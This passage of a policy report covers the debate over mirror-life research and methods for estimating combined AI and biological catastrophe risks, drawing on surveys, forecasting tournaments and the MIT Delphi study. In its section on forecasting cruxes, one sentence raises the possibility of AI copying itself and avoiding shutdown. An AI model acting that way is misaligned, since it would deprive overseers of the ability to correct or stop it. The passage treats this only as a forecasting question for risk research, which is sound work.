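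The claim also became weaker before publication. The organisers had asked specialists to attack the hypothesis that mirror cells would pose an existential threat, but the authors wrote in Science that they could not rule out a catastrophe. The published version reflects the evidence more honestly, but it is much harder to refute, since a critic would have to show that catastrophe is nearly impossible. Esvelt told Ornes that nobody has made a meaningful attempt to refute the hypothesis. Critics could do so more easily if the authors had described the "compelling evidence" that would change their minds.

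No one can settle by argument how a living mirror bacterium would behave. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist the cutting that precedes an antibody response, and do not reliably trigger antibodies. Smith adds that patients who lack just one important immune pathway often die young, so a microbe that escaped several pathways might be very dangerous. But a healthy person who meets an unfamiliar microbe differs from a patient with a damaged immune system. At least one study also suggests that some antibodies bind more readily to right-handed amino acids, the kind a mirror bacterium would contain. The biochemist Michael Kay, one of the 38, acknowledged in a statement quoted by IFLScience that the group did not have enough information to estimate the risk definitively.

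Researchers could reduce this uncertainty by exposing immune cells or laboratory animals to mirror molecules that cannot copy themselves. Adamala and colleagues are open to such research as long as nobody makes a mirror bacterium or its key components. These experiments could show whether an immune system detects the molecules, but not whether a population of mirror bacteria would survive for years in a forest.

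### What the critics say

Andrew Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas, doubts that mirror organisms would survive. He told Zadeh that people who moved to a world where every molecule had the opposite handedness would do badly, because they could not eat most of the food and would face fierce competition from organisms that could. He thinks those calling for a halt have not taken this problem seriously enough.

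Sebastian Oehm, one of the 38, accepts that mirror bacteria would grow more slowly than natural ones. He argues that they could live on nutrients that have no handedness, and that with few predators they would still multiply faster than they died. The disagreement is therefore about whether births would outnumber deaths. To use invented numbers, a population of 100 mirror bacteria that gained 20 new cells a day and lost 10 would grow by 10% a day. If scarce food cut the new cells to eight, it would shrink by 2% a day. Neither slow growth nor a lack of predators is therefore enough to determine whether the population would grow.

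Ellington also objects to the attention that mirror life receives. He ranks it at about number 382 on his list of threats to humanity, and thinks that money and effort should go to dangers like the recent pandemic. Alexander Titus, who served on the US commission on emerging biotechnology, worries that biosecurity specialists who keep raising hypothetical threats will lose the public's trust. These arguments are about priorities, and could be right even if mirror bacteria would be deadly. They are strongest against large new defence programmes and weaker against a decision not to build the organism, which gives up little while nobody is trying to build it.

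Ellington's more worrying example is the transistor. If people had stopped work on it because social media might one day cause harm, they would have lost computers and the internet. But a transistor, unlike a mirror organism, cannot copy itself, and governments can still regulate what people build with it. His point applies better to the chemistry leading towards a mirror organism, because some of that chemistry may produce valuable drugs.

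Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, makes mirror molecules. In Nature's *Mirror of the unknown*, published in September 2025, he stresses that making such molecules is far from making a mirror organism. His laboratory needed nearly four years to make one fragment of a mirror protein, which was the longest fragment anyone had reported. To make a mirror bacterium, scientists would have to correctly assemble hundreds to thousands of components, many of which they have not yet characterised. Nobody can yet assemble a self-replicating cell even from ordinary biological parts.

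Zhu's argument is about how soon the danger could arrive, not how bad it would be. He acknowledges that mirror molecules resist decay and cause a mild immune response, properties that make them useful as drugs but could make some mirror organisms harmful. The 38 authors agree with him that a mirror bacterium is far beyond present science, and put it at least a decade away. They want to use that time to set limits, while he thinks the possibility is too distant to justify limiting basic research now.

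Another criticism concerns the immune system. Glycans, the sugars that coat the surfaces of cells, already exist in both left- and right-handed forms, including on some microbes that cause disease, and immune systems can recognise both. Derda and colleagues made this point in a letter to Science and proposed analysing whether immune systems might recognise mirror glycans too.

If they do, a mirror bacterium would not be invisible to the body, although journalists have sometimes described it that way. Detection alone might not save the patient, because immune cells would still have to swallow the bacterium and break it down with molecules that may not fit its own. The objection is still useful because it identifies a particular claim that could be wrong, and researchers can investigate that claim without making an organism.

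### The 2025 National Academies workshop

The US National Academies held a workshop in Washington on 29 and 30 September 2025, requested and funded by the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. The organisers spent the first day on definitions, molecules and their uses, and left most of the discussion of cells, health and the environment for the second. The order mattered because participants who start with catastrophic risks may judge every mirror molecule by them, although a drug that cannot replicate poses few of those risks.

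The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the published record, names the person who made each main point and states that the points are not a consensus. Naming people is more informative than summarising what "many participants" thought. Karl Thompson said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking. Nicholas Adams, who co-chaired the planning committee, thought that natural barriers might limit progress towards a self-replicating mirror organism. Wagstaff wanted a research agenda to narrow the gap between experts' assessments of the risk.

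Participants also listed questions they could not answer, including whether mirror organisms could survive in natural environments and how quickly an immune system would respond to them. Esvelt and Vaughn Cooper, both among the 38 authors, helped raise the question of whether natural predators could eat mirror organisms. Yet Esvelt told Ornes that the main uncertainty is which mirror bacterium would be worst, not whether mirror life is dangerous. The list of questions suggests that many specialists are less sure of the danger than he is.

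Accounts also differ on whether anyone still wants to make mirror life. Smith told Ornes that he thought no one really believed scientists should make it on the present evidence. But the University of Kent, in its account of the American universities' meeting, reports that some people see a self-replicating mirror system as an attractive platform for manufacturing or medicine, while others think nobody should build one.

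An exchange at the workshop showed a weakness in the usual way of judging risky research. Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan proposed asking whether an experiment would clearly benefit humanity, whether a safer method could answer the same question and whether the researchers could do the work securely. Gerald Epstein of RAND replied that these questions were not enough if the experiment might end multicellular life. Imperiale agreed that no benefit could justify such a risk if the danger were clear, and said he had meant his questions for the whole range of mirror research. This leaves open how to judge an experiment when the possible danger is enormous but nobody knows whether it is real.

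The law professor Alta Charo warned about careless definitions. Some early bans on human cloning also covered ordinary laboratory work, and some bans on fetal tissue research covered embryos, because their drafters had defined the biology badly. She also argued that a moratorium without a test for ending it is effectively a prohibition, and criticised the organisers of a 2015 summit on human gene editing for advising a moratorium until there was a "societal consensus" without explaining what would count as one.

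### Whether to stop before a mirror ribosome

Much of the dispute now concerns the ribosome, the machinery in a cell that makes proteins. Chemists build mirror proteins slowly and at great expense, whereas a working mirror ribosome could make them in quantity. Adamala wants to stop before anyone builds one, because she thinks going from there to a self-replicating organism would be fairly straightforward. Glass told Zadeh that a mirror ribosome would change the estimate of 10 to 30 years.

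Zhu has been trying to make a simplified mirror ribosome since 2016 and says he is still years away. He expects it to produce only short proteins, but thinks it could greatly speed up the search for new drugs. He also thinks a large gap would remain between a mirror ribosome and a living cell, and some participants at the National Academies workshop thought there might be significant technical hurdles between the two. Although Ellington doubts the danger, the National Academies record him as the person who said that a mirror ribosome might be a red line.

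The Science article aims to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, but it does not mention ribosomes. Evans and colleagues support the ban on mirror bacteria but complain that the article gives too little guidance on the research leading up to them. A scientist could interpret it as allowing everything up to the last easy step, or as forbidding anything that might one day help make them. They compare research to a slippery slope and propose barriers along it, where scientists and the public would stop and decide whether to continue.

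| Research would pause before anyone makes | What scientists could do until then | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary ribosome from scratch | Continue most current research | Holds up useful work unrelated to mirror life |
| A mirror ribosome | Make other mirror molecules | May delay better ways of producing mirror drugs |
| A membrane or cell wall around mirror machinery | Use mirror ribosomes outside cells | Scientists and companies may have invested too much to stop |
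| A mirror cell that can reproduce | Make a mirror cell that cannot reproduce | Few would do the work if they could go no further |
| A mirror cell that can live outside the laboratory | Grow mirror cells under tight control | Someone could remove the safeguards |

A good barrier, in their view, is easy to recognise and marks a difference that people care about. Their model is the line between editing genes in a living patient and making changes that children inherit, which has held for about 50 years. By contrast, a rule that allows gene editing only for "serious" disease is open to endless argument about which diseases are serious. For mirror life, they suggest, without insisting on it, that making a mirror ribosome could be the prohibited step for now, since everyone would know if a scientist had taken it.

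Two scientists replied in *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. A physical scientist at RAND argued that decision points would not stop someone who wants to cause a catastrophe, because they work only for people who follow rules. Such a person could not do the long and expensive basic research alone, the scientist argued, so the best defence is for legitimate laboratories not to do it for them. The scientist wanted laboratories to stop far enough short of mirror life that the remaining work would be practically impossible, even if this meant giving up some benefits.

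The reply is persuasive about the later barriers, because a pause protects people only while it lasts. If scientists stop at a barrier, decide they can proceed safely and publish their results, less careful people can use those results, and nobody can take them back. Scientists at a decision point should therefore ask whether their own laboratory is safe and what the most dangerous reader could do with the published work. The two proposals are compatible at the ribosome, since that barrier could become the edge of the firebreak unless new evidence showed that the remaining gap was wide.

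The other reply came from a University of Minnesota biologist who had worked on mirror cells. The biologist thought scientists had regulated themselves successfully in this case, but only because they were lucky enough to notice the danger in time. The biologist therefore welcomed decision points as a way to rely less on luck. A barrier in 2019 would have helped only if it had also led to an immunologist being consulted.

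The disagreement about the gap between a mirror ribosome and a mirror cell may become easier to resolve as scientists try to build ordinary cells from non-living parts. If they succeed, others might copy their method with mirror parts, and a mirror ribosome will be more dangerous than it would be today. Their success would therefore be a good time to review the rules on mirror components, whatever barrier is in force.

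AI could also make mirror life possible sooner, but the main documents contain little about this. Adamala and colleagues do not mention AI in the Science article. The team behind the National Academies workshop included specialists in AI and machine learning, and one participant asked what breakthroughs might shorten the path to a mirror organism, but none of the listed take-aways or technical questions mentions AI. AI might help scientists design molecules or plan experiments, but it may do less to speed up slow laboratory work like the four years Zhu's group spent on one protein fragment. Anyone who quotes the estimate of 10 to 30 years should explain what they assume about AI.

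### Keeping the danger quiet

The scientists discussed mirror life mostly in private for almost three years, from Esvelt's dinner with Relman in February 2022 until December 2024. They began briefing governments in the second half of 2024. Relman briefed officials at the White House, people in the defence community and the National Security Agency. According to Glass, members of the group also briefed the United Nations, the governments of Britain and Singapore, and Brazilian science funders, and communicated indirectly with the Chinese government. A few weeks before publication, Glass told a committee of synthetic biology professionals about mirror life, but they could not yet discuss it in public.

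Glass told Ornes that they did not want to surprise anybody. Waiting also meant that if a specialist had found a fatal mistake in 2023, the public would have been spared a false alarm that might have been hard to withdraw. It also gave officials time to prepare for questions.

But secrecy made the test less thorough. The letter about glycans came only after publication, and the authors do not list glycan research among their group's areas of expertise. If they had invited one glycan specialist, they could have dealt with the objection in the report itself. Secrecy also left other researchers unaware of the danger. According to Zadeh, members of the team that won the 2019 grants recognised it only around 2024, about two years after Relman heard of it.

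The choice of whom to tell first also carries risks. Defence officials can help prevent a danger, but some may also wonder whether it has military uses. The group's authors included scientists working in China, yet the Chinese government heard only indirectly, while American officials received briefings in person. If any large country could create the danger, it is wise to tell the main governments directly and at about the same time, so that none suspects the others of using the warning to gain an advantage.

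### What the bird flu papers showed

Scientists and officials had argued about secrecy in biology before. In 2011 two laboratories, one in the United States and one in the Netherlands, submitted papers about versions of H5N1 bird flu they had made that could spread through the air between ferrets. The natural virus had killed about half of the people with reported infections, compared with less than 1% for seasonal flu, but it did not spread easily between humans. The US government found out about the experiments only when the researchers tried to publish them.

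A federal advisory board on biosecurity, which included Imperiale, recommended publishing the general finding but giving the exact mutations only to people who needed them. The board wanted health officials to be able to watch for a dangerous change in wild viruses. Someone would have had to decide who qualified and trust every recipient not to pass the information on. The researchers revised their papers, and the board consulted them, the journals and public health authorities before recommending publication of both revised papers.

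Imperiale concludes that scientists should review such experiments before doing them. Once the viruses existed and the papers were written, the board could only choose between releasing dangerous information and trying to contain it. The mirror-life group gave its warning much earlier, before anyone had an organism to steal or a working method to copy.

The flu papers also differed in containing specific results from a finished experiment, which a skilled person might have been able to use. The idea that a mirror organism would be dangerous had been in print since 1992, and knowing it does not enable anyone to make one. Zadeh reports that George Church, a Harvard geneticist and one of the 38, has said that someone "sufficiently mischievous" could already start from published work. If he is right, hiding the warning would do little to stop that person and would deprive everyone else of the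 chance to respond.

A detailed account of how to overcome the remaining obstacles could help a malicious reader, even if its author meant it as a warning. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommend considering the risks of secrecy alongside those of sharing. For a claimed danger, this usually means publishing the reasons for believing it and withholding instructions for causing it. For instance, outsiders could check the argument about immune systems without a plan for building a mirror organism.

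Critics sometimes need a dangerous detail to judge whether the claim is true. The convener can then show it to a small panel that includes known sceptics, and publish the panel's conclusion and any dissent. This is less reliable than open criticism because the convener may not know who should have been invited but wasn't. The convener should therefore keep as little as possible secret and review every year whether it still needs to be.

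### Explaining the risk in public

Newspapers covered the warning in December 2024, but most people paid little attention. The bioethicist Laurie Zoloth, who had heard Glass's advance briefing, expected an outcry and was shocked when none came. In October 2025, the chair of a panel at a large synthetic biology competition in Paris polled the audience about mirror life. Around a third had read about it extensively, but most had heard little or nothing about it.

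In the 2026 RAND publication *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*, Parker, Crawford and colleagues argue that governments should lead the effort to explain mirror life. They recommend accessible language, transparency, careful use of analogies, different messages for different audiences, and preparation for objections and false claims.

Analogies need particular care because they can lead people to accept an answer to a disputed question without noticing. Scientists have called mirror life a "space invader" and compared it to an invasive species. Both comparisons suggest that the organism would thrive once it arrived, which Ellington doubts. At the National Academies workshop, Imperiale worried that even the term "mirror life" might make people think scientists were playing God, and he wanted a clear distinction between organisms that replicate and molecules that do not.

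It would also be a mistake to treat every objection as a misunderstanding. A government can correct the false claim that mirror bacteria already exist, but whether immune systems might recognise the sugars of mirror bacteria is an open scientific question. An official who dismissed both objections as misinformation would lose the trust of the specialists whose criticism the working group had asked for.

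## Estimating the probability of a combined catastrophe

Officials who accept that a danger is possible still need to know roughly how likely it is. A one-in-a-million annual chance of an engineered pandemic might justify a small research grant, but a one-in-a-hundred chance would justify a large public programme. AI combined with biology or nuclear command has never caused a catastrophe, so there are no past cases to count, and most estimates come from asking people how likely they think one is.

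*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2024) reviewed 67 published claims about the probability of human extinction, the collapse of civilisation and similar disasters. About 45% of the sources relied at least partly on opinion, including every source that discussed AI. Mathematical models still require judgement. Scientists who used the same simple model to estimate whether research on altered flu viruses would start a pandemic got answers that differed by a factor of more than ten million, because they used different inputs.

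### How a group produces an estimate

A Delphi study collects estimates in rounds, usually in writing and anonymously. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes one run by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. In September 2025, experts rated a list of AI risks and could explain their ratings. In October, they saw charts of everyone's answers, read the anonymous explanations and could revise their own ratings. They repeated this in November, using the October results. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

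Suppose nine members of a Delphi panel put the chance of an engineered pandemic at about 1% and the tenth puts it at 30%. Her explanation may show that she counted any outbreak, even one that killed a dozen people, and she can then correct her estimate in the next round. Or she may know about a weakness in the screening of DNA orders that the others didn't know about, and they may raise their estimates. Panel members answer anonymously, so a junior researcher can contradict a Nobel laureate without worrying about future job prospects.

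A horizon scan usually comes before estimation and helps organisers decide which subjects deserve an estimate. In a typical scan, each participant sends in a few emerging issues and the organisers merge them into a long list. Participants privately score every issue for novelty, plausibility and likely effect. They discuss the highest-scoring issues, often after looking into a subject outside their own field, then score again and publish a short list.

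The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Horizon Scanning 2026* (2026) drew on 192 scientists and technologists, including experts from 11 scientific networks, and looked 12 months and five years ahead. The board's main concern was that regulation, access and public trust are falling behind what the technologies can do. The board says the scan is not predictive, and its key messages contain no probabilities. They present AI and biotechnology together as ways to improve health and protect the climate, but do not cover how one might make the other more dangerous. The scan could help a diplomat plan an agenda, but it does not show how much any danger has grown.

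In a forecasting tournament, participants compete to give the most accurate probabilities on questions that have a fixed date and a clear rule for settling them. One common scoring method squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives rain a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it rains and 0.81 if it stays dry. "Superforecasters" are people whose scores show unusually accurate predictions over many questions.

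The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, added several rounds of argument. Participants first made forecasts alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and specialists, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's reasoning. Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100, so on such questions the organisers rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say and for writing persuasive explanations.

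### What separate panels leave out

All three methods can miss a combined risk if the organisers ask about each technology separately. Suppose one panel estimates a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe over some period, and another estimates a 1% chance of a biological catastrophe, assuming that attackers get no help from AI. An official who adds the two figures gets 2%, which may leave out biological attacks aided by AI.

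Now suppose there is an even chance that AI will help attackers enough to multiply the biological risk by five. The biological risk is then 1% in half of the possible futures and 5% in the other half:

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 5% = 3%

The biological risk is three times the second panel's figure, and the total is about 4%. Even if both panels answered their own questions correctly, an estimate of the chance that AI will help attackers is still missing. The first panel's 1% is not an estimate of that chance, because AI could help many attackers without causing a catastrophe of its own.

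The general formula is:

P(B) = P(B|A) × P(A) + P(B|not A) × P(not A)

Here B is the catastrophe and A is substantial help from AI, which may change the probability of B. P(B|A) means the probability of B if A is true. A panel has to estimate the probability of A, the probability of B if A is true, and the probability of B if A is false. The probability of "not A" is 100% minus P(A).

The organisers have to define A so that an outsider could tell whether it had happened. For example, "by the end of 2028, a trial shows that AI doubles the number of novices who complete a given laboratory task" is specific enough, but "AI becomes dangerous" is too vague. The organisers also have to keep the same period and death toll for B throughout. AI specialists are better placed to estimate P(A), and biosecurity specialists to estimate the other two numbers, but both groups need to discuss the definition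 of A together. Otherwise, the biosecurity specialists may imagine a much more capable AI assistant than the one the AI specialists are forecasting.

It also helps to ask experts separately for the overall probability of B and check whether it agrees with the formula. An expert who puts the total at 1%, the chance of A at 50% and the risk with A at 5% has made a mistake, because futures with A already contribute 2.5% to the total.

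A conditional probability can still mislead someone who wants to know what a policy would achieve. A forecaster may think that a world with very capable AI would also have cheaper laboratory robots, so their estimate of P(B|A) would include the danger from those robots. To find out what restricting AI would accomplish, the organisers need to ask how the risk would change if the AI were different but everything else stayed the same.

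The same problem arises in nuclear command. In a hypothetical example, AI software endorses 10% of false attack warnings, and officers who judge the evidence independently miss 10% of those errors. Both safeguards would then fail in 1% of false alarms. But if the officers mostly rely on the software, they might miss 80% of its errors, and both safeguards would fail in 8% of false alarms. Separate panels studying the software and the officers could each report a failure rate of only 10%, which would make the combined risk look lower than it is.

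Real combinations have more than one condition. Ten true-or-false conditions give 1,024 possible futures, too many for a questionnaire. In a Bayesian network, researchers draw the conditions as a diagram and ask only about the links between conditions that directly affect each other. Beard, Rowe and Fox rate these networks highly for handling uncertainty, but found that nobody had yet used one to study existential risk directly. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) describe a related method, cross-impact analysis, in which experts estimate how events are correlated. They encourage AI companies to try it, though they recommend the Delphi technique more strongly.

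Without such questions, researchers have to estimate the probability from forecasts that other people made for different purposes. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses the 2022 tournament to estimate how dangerous advances in biology might be. This requires the chance that some other event will transform or end society first. The paper adds the experts' 5.1% chance of extinction from causes other than engineered pandemics to a 25% chance of transformative AI, which gives 30.1%. The same addition for superforecasters gives 3.65%. The paper acknowledges that its AI experts and biosecurity experts were different people. Adding the figures could also count some futures twice, since transformative AI might cause the extinction.

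### Five exercises and what they asked

Since 2008, researchers have tried to estimate the probability of catastrophe in several ways. Their results are hard to compare because they used different definitions. Only one of the five exercises below was designed mainly to measure how one technology changes the danger from another.

| Exercise | Participants | What counted as the disaster | Did it ask about combinations? | Did discussion move opinions? |
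|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford survey, 2008 | People at a conference on catastrophic risks | At least a million deaths, at least a billion deaths, or extinction, before 2100 | No, it listed separate causes | It asked only once |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | 89 superforecasters and 80 experts | A tenth of humanity dying within five years, or extinction | Its main questions covered separate causes and the total | Very little |
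| Adversarial collaboration on AI, 2023 | 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics | Extinction or permanent collapse caused by AI, before 2100 | Only indirectly, through conditional questions | Slightly |
| Study of AI-enabled biological risk, 2025 | 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters | A human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 | Yes | It was a survey without a debate |
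| MIT Delphi study, 2026 | 272 AI experts | More than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable social harm, within five years | Inside some categories, but not between them | The main paper gives no figure |

The 2008 survey is mainly of historical interest. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of the Future of Humanity Institute informally surveyed people at the Oxford conference. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction before 2100 was 19%. For extinction from specific causes, the median estimates were 5% for superintelligent AI, 5% for weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, 2% for an engineered pandemic and 1% for nuclear war. Few specialists today would consider nanotechnology as great a risk as AI, which shows how much such estimates depend on the concerns of their time.

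In the 2022 tournament, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 9%. The groups were proportionally further apart on extinction caused by AI, at 3% for AI experts and 0.38% for superforecasters. Months of discussion hardly changed this gap, even though both groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years.

The institute then tried to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 22 people spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading, writing and talking on video calls. The sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the worried group spent a median of 31. Participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change somebody's mind about the risk over the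 whole century.

At the start, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI, and the median sceptic gave 0.10%. At the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Outside events contributed to even this small change. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take notice of AI after the release of GPT-4. Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap.

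One of the questions expected to narrow the disagreement most was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would worry more if testers found this, and the worried group would worry somewhat less if they did not. But learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Much of the disagreement was about timing, since the groups' forecasts were closer over a longer period. The worried group gave a 40% chance that AI would do severe harm to humanity within a thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%.

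The sceptics' leading cruxes included the development of lethal technologies. Some sceptics doubted that an AI could kill everyone unless it had strong physical capabilities. A panel that included weapons specialists might make more progress on that question than another month of argument about AI alone.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) asked directly about a combination of technologies, surveying specialists in biology and biosecurity along with generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, one of 13 possible advances in the survey (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*).

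The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, and at 0.4% if there were also protections against misuse of the models and a legal duty to screen orders for synthetic DNA. The study's threshold of 100,000 deaths is well below most definitions of a global catastrophe, so these figures are not directly comparable with the tournament's.

A separate analysis, *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, models attacks by individuals and estimates a similar increase in the annual probability of an epidemic, from 0.15% to 1.0%. It estimates that this increase would cause an average of 12,000 additional deaths a year. Dividing the deaths by the added probability gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, though most years would have no such epidemic. Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the analysis and gave similar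 medians, but all their forecasts were highly uncertain.

### The MIT figures and what they leave open

The MIT study has the most participants of the five studies and the most alarming figures. For each of 24 AI risks, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this first assuming that companies and governments add no new safeguards, then assuming that companies and governments make practical and affordable efforts.

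The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if no new safeguards were introduced. Their average estimate was 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyber attacks. Assuming practical safeguards, they put both at about 12% and no risk below 5%.

For each of the 18 causes, the panel's number covers more than the chance of a million deaths. The definition of catastrophe also included a financial loss of $100 billion, which is less than the damage Hurricane Katrina caused in 2005, and "authoritarian lock-in", which has no obvious equivalent in deaths or dollars. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives the full definition beside the headline result, but a journalist could easily quote the percentage without it.

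The study also reports the mean, which a few very high answers can raise. If nine people say 1% and one says 60%, the mean is 6.9%, but the median is still 1%. The choice between mean and median may explain part of the difference between MIT's figures and the Forecasting Research Institute's. Most of the rest probably comes from the definitions and from who answered. Saeri and colleagues note that the 2022 tournament's estimates for catastrophes by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, with a threshold of about 800 million deaths.

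In the study, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under either "dangerous capabilities" or "weapons and cyberattacks". The experts' percentages for those categories therefore include some combined risk, but nobody can tell how much, and adding the percentages together would count some disasters twice.

The panel also gave no estimate of the chance that at least one of the 24 catastrophes would happen. Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to infer a high overall probability, because the risks are likely to be correlated. Suppose 18 risks each had exactly a 10% chance. The chance of at least one would be 85% if they were independent, but 10% if they always occurred together. To estimate the overall risk, the researchers would have needed to ask how often the catastrophes would occur together.

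### Forecasts that researchers could check

Forecasters have already been wrong about AI and biology, in both directions. Most participants in the 2025 study expected that AI would not match the top team on the virology test until after 2030. The institute, working with the biosecurity group SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, before the study was published.

By the experts' own figures, the arrival of the new capability should have raised their risk estimates considerably. A forecaster who puts the risk at 0.3% overall and at 1.5% with the capability can give the capability at most a 20% chance of arriving, since 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Once it arrived, the forecaster should have raised the overall estimate to about 1.5% or explained why the test no longer seemed so important.

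The institute's next survey suggests that the test mattered less than the experts had thought. After August 2025, the institute asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about the risk of an outbreak in 2028. Their median estimate was again 0.3%, although the definition now also covered outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The comparison is imperfect because the panel was different. But if passing the virology test had raised the risk fivefold, one would expect a survey taken months later to show some increase.

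That group also predicted the results of the laboratory trial with 153 novices. The median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with AI to complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. Virologists were the least accurate, with a median forecast of 40%, and superforecasters were the most accurate, at 16%. The Forecasting Research Institute cautions that the groups were small and the differences between them uncertain. Specialists may forget how hard their work is for a beginner because they rarely see one attempt it unsupervised.

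Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents learned the trial's results and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range of estimates became much narrower. An experiment and an exchange of forecasts had reduced disagreement, which eight weeks of argument about AI had largely failed to do. It probably helped that the trial's result was indisputable and that the question concerned 2028 rather than the rest of the century.

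Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and the tournament's experts gave it an 8.6% chance. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

Forecasters seem to have underestimated how quickly AI would pass written tests, then overestimated how much this would help a person in a laboratory. A panel that corrected only the first mistake would exaggerate the combined risk. Organisers should therefore ask separately when AI will pass the test, whether people can use its advice, and how many of those people would cause harm.

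### How far to trust the numbers

Critics of these exercises point out that nobody has a track record of predicting global catastrophes. Ten years without a disaster would give an official little help in deciding which forecaster to believe. The chance of such a decade would be 97% if the true annual risk were 0.3%, and still 86% if it were 1.5%.

Forecasters can build a track record on smaller questions, and Beard, Rowe and Fox cite evidence that a few hours of training helps most people judge how uncertain they should be, which is a good reason to prefer trained forecasters. But success on small questions does not settle the large ones. The 15 people who best predicted the laboratory trial and related outcomes gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, close to the whole group's 0.3%. Individual answers varied far more, with the middle half of the 77 forecasters spanning a 200-fold range from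 0.005% to 1%.

Panels may also attract people who already share a view. Anyone could nominate themselves for the MIT study. Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, which are often the ones that worry them most. About 79% of the experts came from Europe or North America. In the 2023 collaboration, the worried participants came through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and through the effective altruism movement, a network that tries to use evidence to do the most good. This resembles the earlier complaint that a small community defines existential risk.

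Recruiting opponents, as the 2023 organisers did, at least makes the disagreement visible. Averaging their answers would be a mistake, because the midpoint between the two sides' typical estimates of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, a figure that neither side's typical participant believed. Publishing both estimates with the reasons for each is more useful.

Anchoring is harder to detect. People who see a number tend to stay close to it, even when it tells them little, so participants in a Delphi study may move towards the first round's average just because they have seen it. Rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's answers, as the 2022 tournament did, could have a similar effect. The range might have been narrower after the laboratory trial because of the evidence, because participants saw other people's forecasts, or both.

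Organisers can reduce the problem by collecting private estimates before anyone sees the group's answer. They could also show the reasons to everyone but the numbers to only half of the panel. If the half that saw the numbers converged much more than the other half, anchoring would be the likely cause. This would require almost no extra resources, and a panel as large as MIT's has enough people to try it.

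The last objection is that a figure like 21.5% looks more exact than it is. The MIT study gives a range of 16.9% to 26.4% for it, but that range only shows how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. If the experts were all wrong in the same direction, the true risk could lie far outside the range. During testing, the researchers raised the financial threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion, and such a change could move the answers by more than the published range.

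Refusing to give numbers would not make anyone's judgement more accurate, and it can hide disagreement. Two advisers may both call a pandemic "unlikely" when one means 10% and the other means one in a million, and a minister who hears only the word cannot know that they disagree. Asking both advisers for conditional estimates, such as the risk with and without AI, helps to locate the disagreement. If their estimates differ only when AI is included, the next study should test what AI adds to the risk.

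Officials should also check whether their decision depends on the exact figure. The bioterrorism model estimates that AI would cause 12,000 additional deaths a year on average. If that estimate is ten times too high, the corrected figure of 1,200 deaths a year could still justify an inexpensive system for screening DNA orders, but it would be a much weaker argument for banning a whole class of AI models. Officials would want better evidence than any of these panels has produced before imposing such a ban.

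## Bringing in the public

Experts can judge how large a danger is, but they have no special authority to decide what people should give up to reduce it, so some organisers put that question to lay people. In a citizens' assembly, people chosen by lottery usually meet several times and write recommendations. A deliberative poll surveys a larger sample before and after discussion and does not produce an agreed text. In a consensus conference, a format from Denmark, 10 to 15 people question experts and write a joint report. Public dialogues are less structured and may last only a day.

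One argument for including the public is that people who would suffer from an accident should have a say before someone else takes the risk. Another is that outsiders ask questions that specialists leave out. At Asilomar in 1975, a law professor told the biologists that they were not competent to weigh the risks of their experiments against the benefits.

Opponents reply that the science is too difficult, that the meetings cost too much and that the organisers can steer the result through their choice of question, reading and experts. Some political scientists also doubt that discussion improves people's judgement. Some think people cling to their first opinion whatever they hear, while others think people give in to the majority. Michael Cobb reviews these objections in *Creating informed public opinion* (2011).

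The technical objection is strong if organisers ask lay people to estimate a probability, but much weaker if they ask them what a given reduction in risk is worth. The strength of the other objections depends on how the organisers run the meetings.

### The Cambridge board of 1976

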